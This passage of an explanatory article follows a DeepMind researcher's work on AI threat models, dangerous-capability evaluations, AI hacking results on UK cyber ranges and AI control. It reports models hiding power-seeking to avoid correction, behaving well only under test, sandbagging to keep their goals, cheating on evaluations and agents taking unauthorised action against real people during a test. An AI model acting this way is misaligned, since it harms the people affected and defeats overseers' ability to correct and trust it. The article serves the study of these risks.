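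In the A2 scenario, A2 must be able to distinguish training from real use, which has become more realistic since 2022. Barzdukas and colleagues cite extensive evidence that leading models can often distinguish artificial tests from real deployment, though a model can have this ability without having a hidden goal.

### The team's consensus on how a catastrophe could happen

On 1 November 2022, a few weeks after the paper, eight members of the team published *Clarifying AI X-risk* (existential risk). Vika's collection lists Phuong among the authors, with Kenton, Shah, Krakovna, Varma, Kumar, David Lindner and Elliot Catt. The same eight wrote the accompanying *Threat Model Literature Review* by zac_kenton (Kenton's forum handle), Shah and colleagues (2022), which summarises other researchers' threat models (step-by-step accounts of how misaligned AI could lead to catastrophe).

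The team sorted these accounts by technical cause and by the path from that cause to disaster. The causes are specification gaming and goal misgeneralization, and one account can involve both. The paths are a single misaligned system seeking power and complicated interactions among many systems that society can no longer do without. The team counted a failure as specification gaming if even one item of training feedback was bad, though it admitted that one bad item among a huge number would probably have made no difference.

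They then looked for an account that they could all accept. They asked which route would be the most likely if a catastrophe from misaligned AI did happen, and left aside how likely such a catastrophe was. Their answer runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers reach AGI mainly by scaling up existing methods. They train a large model on huge amounts of data and then fine-tune it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of its answers serve as the reward.
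2. Fine-tuning produces a system that compares plans by their expected results and picks the best. Such planning is much more useful for these tasks than for predicting text.
3. The measure by which the system ranks plans is not the one its designers intended. Specification gaming and goal misgeneralization both contribute, the second slightly more.
4. The system seeks power, because power helps with almost any goal. It hides this, because people would correct or stop it if they knew.
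5. Researchers struggle to see what is going on inside it, and the people in charge do not respond adequately to early warning signs.

Phuong wrote the post with seven co-authors, and it is not her own forecast. It gives no probability that the whole sequence will happen. It also notes that researchers still disagreed about how hard alignment is and what would count as a solution. The team thought that alignment researchers agreed more than their arguments suggested, since many threat models identified similar sources of risk. That agreement is useful for choosing research projects, but it is limited as evidence because the accounts came from a small field whose members read and built on one another's work.

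The first step has held up well, since developers have continued to scale up these models and train them in several stages. The steps from there to a hidden pursuit of power are much harder to support with the small experiments on goal misgeneralization. An agent that follows the wrong partner has an unintended goal but no plan to deceive anyone. Phuong's later work on dangerous-capability evaluations addresses the separate question of whether a model has the skills for such a plan.

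### The sharp left turn

Phuong had already worked on a more specific threat model, the "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas while the methods that kept it aligned stop working. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit research group, had warned of this earlier in 2022. On 12 August, Phuong and three co-authors tried to make the threat model more concrete in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (Vika, Varma and colleagues, 2022). They presented the post as work in progress and set out Soares's position without adopting it.

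They divided it into three claims. The first is that the system's abilities will generalise to many domains, including ones its developers never trained it on. Two optional additions, that the abilities might all generalise together or that they might do so in a sudden jump, make this claim more alarming. The second claim is that alignment techniques that worked before will fail during this transition. The third is that people will be unable to step in, either because the transition happens too fast for them to notice or because they can't fix the problem in time.

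Most of the post is about how the first claim could come true. Human culture changes much faster than human genes, because people pass on what they learn within a lifetime. An AI system might similarly start to improve outside its training process, for example by writing notes to itself or getting a memory that grows over time. It could improve suddenly if it gained one missing ability that many of its skills depended on. A system that came to understand its own situation, including how its developers train and use it, could use its existing skills much more effectively in planning.

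The post gives less support for the second claim. It lists the arguments that general intelligence has a simple core but alignment does not, and that accepting correction does not come naturally to a capable system, but it leaves the mechanisms to a sequel, which Phuong did not co-write. In *Sharp Left Turn*, a later reviewer complained that many readers had missed the mechanisms in Soares's argument. The reviewer read him as describing specific processes that break alignment as abilities grow, a stronger claim than that abilities generalise better than alignment does.

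The sequel's plan was to find a model with good goals before the transition and rely on it to preserve them. One commenter objected that a system could keep its goals and still be dangerous, because those goals might have matched people's wishes only while the system was weak and could lead somewhere else once it became more capable. One author agreed that the plan didn't address this problem, since it assumed the model's goals were good to begin with. The objection describes a case of goal misgeneralization in which the new situation is the growth in the system's own abilities.

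There is also disagreement about whether the turn would be sharp. If abilities grow gradually and developers realign the system at every step, they may never see all their methods fail at once. The team's consensus in November did not depend on a sudden jump. In a later review of the August post, one of its authors wrote that the consensus included claims that abilities generalise widely and that people fail to intervene. It probably also needed a weaker version of the second claim, in which some alignment techniques fail on more powerful systems, for instance because researchers' tools do not detect deceptive reasoning.

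## Dangerous-capability evaluations and her current role, 2023 to 2026

The threat models of 2022 involved AI systems with skills that few existing tests were designed to measure, such as deceiving people, planning over long periods and breaking into computers. Phuong was the fourth of 21 authors on a May 2023 paper about how to test for such skills. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) argued that developers should check their models for anything that could contribute to harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or political disruption such as a war between states. Her co-authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes.

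### Ability and tendency

The paper distinguishes dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, from alignment evaluations, which measure whether it tends to use its abilities harmfully. For example, a capability evaluation might test whether a model can write working attack code when a researcher asks for it, while an alignment evaluation might test whether it would slip such code into an ordinary programming job.

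Both matter because a criminal can misuse a capable model that has no bad tendencies, and a misaligned model can cause harm without being misused. Shevlane and colleagues suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. Under this rule, a developer can't dismiss a worrying capability by pointing out that the model has behaved well so far.

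One reason for the rule is that good tendencies are much harder to establish. A model may write that it doesn't mind being shut down, but this is little evidence of what it would do given a real chance to prevent a shutdown. Researchers can't try every situation, so Shevlane and colleagues called for a better understanding of how behaviour carries over from one setting to another. Phuong had studied a mathematical version of that problem in her thesis.

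A capability test can show that a model is able to do something, but a model may fail the test only because the researchers asked in the wrong way. GPT-3 had been out for many months before researchers showed that it did much better on some problems when it wrote out intermediate steps. Evaluators therefore have to draw out hidden abilities with better prompts or some extra training.

The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities. Most, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, manipulating people or acquiring weapons, would help someone do damage. But situational awareness is listed because it would help a misaligned model avoid human oversight. It includes a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is being trained, tested or used for real.

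Phuong led one of the early projects, a game called "Make-me-say" that tests how well a language model can manipulate people. The model talks to a person who doesn't know the aim of the game and tries to get them to say a particular word. The game has a clear result and does no damage if the model wins. But getting someone to say a harmless word is much easier than getting them to give up a password, so a win would be an early sign of manipulative skill, not proof that the model is dangerously manipulative.

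### What the results are for

Shevlane and colleagues wanted test results to affect decisions throughout a model's development. Before a big training run, developers would test smaller or earlier models and try to forecast what the new one could do. They would test again at intervals during the run. If the results were bad enough, they would delay or pause training, find the cause, and then change the method or train a weaker model.

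Release would be gradual, with more people getting access as evidence of safety built up. Testing would continue afterwards, because people find new uses for a model and developers connect it to new tools. The paper also recommends sharing risk assessments with outsiders and protecting dangerous models from theft. It raises the possibility of testing models before a company uses them internally, since a model that helps engineers write code could insert subtle flaws.

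The paper was a blueprint, and it left open how bad a result would have to be before a company stopped. It also listed many ways testing could fail or do harm. If developers train a model to pass a particular test, passing no longer shows much about the model. Similarly, Volkswagen's cars passed emissions tests that did not reflect how they ran on the road. Even without such training, a model that understands its situation could behave well only during tests, like the hypothetical A2, so the paper advised against relying on behaviour alone.

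### The 2024 tests of Google's models

In March 2024, Phuong and her colleagues put part of this programme into practice in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, using Google's Gemini models. A later paper on testing AI agents, *ANCHOR* (2026), lists five areas that they covered:

- persuasion and deception
- cybersecurity
- self-proliferation, which Shevlane and colleagues had described as a model escaping its developers' computers, earning money, and renting machines on which to run more AI systems
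- self-reasoning, or how well a model can reason about itself and its circumstances
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks

In notes to a podcast interview with Allan Dafoe, Phuong's DeepMind colleague and a co-author of the 2023 paper, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours wrote that Google's models as of mid-2024 "didn't seem dangerous at all" in tests for misleading people, hacking and spreading autonomously. It called the measurements good but imperfect, since testers can fail to elicit an ability. Research from Anthropic and Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, also suggested that future models might pretend to be less capable to stop developers from changing their goals. DeepMind therefore combined testing with a staged release, starting with its own staff and then trusted outsiders.

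The reassuring result applies only to the models of the time. On self-proliferation, *ANCHOR* cites later research that found 11 of 32 systems able to acquire resources and replicate themselves. That count depends heavily on how hard the test is. Copying files to an unguarded machine is much easier than escaping from a company that is trying to prevent it, and a model would need to do more than copy itself to match the 2023 description. The change since 2024 is easier to measure in cybersecurity.

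### Hacking skills since 2024

Tests of a model's hacking ability often use a cyber range, a simulated network that the model can attack without harming anyone. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built one called The Last Ones, in which a complete attack on a small company network takes 32 steps. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

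Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 and never finished the attack. Counting only finished attacks would have given Opus 4.6 a score of zero, the same as a model that couldn't complete the first step. Shevlane and colleagues had asked for tests with a wide range of difficulty so that researchers could see when a model was approaching a dangerous level.

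Evaluators also measure how long a task a model can handle. A model with a one-hour time horizon at 80 per cent reliability succeeds four times out of five on tasks that take a human expert an hour. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months for cybersecurity tasks, but by February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The horizon grows about 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and almost 6-fold at the second. Newer models then exceeded the faster trend as well.

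AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, lasted a much shorter time than its builders had hoped. The institute spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike The Last Ones, it has strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into it without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

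| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

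Some of the test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. So the result doesn't show that a member of the public could use the model to break into a well-guarded company, but it does mean that a developer can no longer defend its best models by arguing that they lack the skill, as was possible in cybersecurity for the Gemini models of 2024.

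The tests have also become harder to run safely. Shevlane and colleagues had warned that a badly managed evaluation could cause the harm it was meant to measure. In 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained and unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. *Updates on AISI's work* records the incident and the security changes that followed. It also records that AISI found cheating in every one of its cyber capability evaluations, so a high score may partly reflect a skill the test was not meant to measure.

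### Is testing before release overrated?

Rohin Shah, Google DeepMind's head of AGI safety and alignment, thinks the AI safety community puts too much emphasis on testing models before release. He explained why in a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, speaking for himself and not for Google.

His main objection was that companies want to release a model as soon as they have it, which puts strong pressure on researchers to make any pre-release test quick, when they could often do better with more time. He accepted that a safety team can push back, but only up to a point.

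Shah also thinks the benefit is small. Progress in AI has been fairly gradual, so tests of the previous model, or of the new one a month earlier, give a reasonable idea of what to expect. A company can also set its alert threshold well below the level it considers dangerous, so that if the last model stayed under the threshold, the next one is unlikely to reach that level. Google DeepMind's policy on severe risks has used such a safety buffer since its first version.

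How long a buffer lasts depends on the speed of progress. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can handle hacking tasks that take an expert ten hours, and the company sets its alarm at two and a half hours. The time horizon would have to double twice between the alarm and the danger point. That would take 16 months at AISI's November 2025 estimate of the doubling time, but a little over 9 months at its February 2026 estimate. Shah expected that AI might one day speed up AI research so much that progress became very fast in calendar time, though still gradual relative to the computing power and labour that went into it. In that case, a month-old test could be badly out of date.

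Steady improvement can produce results like those on Zero Energy, which look like a problem for his view because GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and the Astra models always did when they finished. This can happen if an attack needs many steps to go right. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, each with the same independent chance of success, and one failure ends the attempt. If the chance per step is 80 per cent, the whole attack works less than once in a thousand tries. At 95 per cent it works about 19 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent about 73 per cent. These figures are only an illustration, because real models can retry a failed step, but they show why a safety buffer should be based on measures of partial progress and not on whether a model has ever completed the whole task.

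The stronger point against relying on earlier models is that experts at AISI misjudged how long their own range would last. Gradual progress helps set a buffer only if people also estimate its speed correctly, and testing the new model is the most direct way to check. Shevlane and colleagues had pointed out that some abilities appear only in larger models, which makes forecasts from smaller ones less reliable. The timing of tests matters most for a company that publishes its model's parameters, because it can't take them back if a later test finds dangerous capabilities.

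The 2023 paper also suggests a partial remedy for rushed tests, which is for industry standards or regulation to set a minimum testing period before release, including time for outside researchers. This would be costly for companies, but it would give them less reason to choose tests for their speed. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in November 2026, before its release. That was long enough to show that the model could break into Zero Energy, but a failure over the same period would have been weaker evidence that it couldn't. AISI has found that how capable a model appears depends on how much computing power the test allows.

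Shah made an exception for tests of how a model tends to behave. Wiblin, the interviewer, asked whether a new model could suddenly be much more capable or much more "evil". Shah thought the first unlikely but the second possible, because small changes late in training can have large effects on behaviour. A company whose case for safety depends on its model's good behaviour does need to check each new model before release. Google already ran these tests for everyday harms, such as helping to write a suicide note or inciting violence.

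Shah also didn't think published scores were a good way to hold companies to account. A result like 10 out of 12 on a set of hacking challenges means little to someone who can't see the challenges or how they were graded. Wiblin raised the complaint that the level of ability companies find troubling seems to rise with each new model. Shah replied that companies learn from each model what to worry about and improve their tests, but he admitted that outsiders can't easily tell this apart from companies loosening their standards. He would prefer independent auditors with enough access to examine the details.

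Shah's argument is strongest against treating public release as the main checkpoint. He thinks a misaligned model could more easily cause trouble inside the company that built it, where it may have extensive permissions, than outside, where it has no access to its own parameters. A test just before public release may therefore come too late. The 2023 paper had already suggested tests before internal use, so the two positions are closer on this point than they first appear.

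### From evaluations to AI control

Phuong now works on the risk from models inside Google DeepMind. As of December 2025, her MATS profile listed her field as "AGI control", with security and monitoring in brackets. AI control means safeguards meant to prevent severe harm even if the model is misaligned. The profile also mentions her earlier evaluations of stealth and situational awareness, two abilities a model would need to scheme against its developers.

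Those evaluations and her current work support different arguments for safety. If a model is too weak to deceive its developers or evade their oversight, they can argue that it is safe to use, whatever its aims. Once a model has those skills, its developers need either good evidence that its aims are harmless or safeguards that work without that evidence. AI control is an attempt to provide those safeguards.
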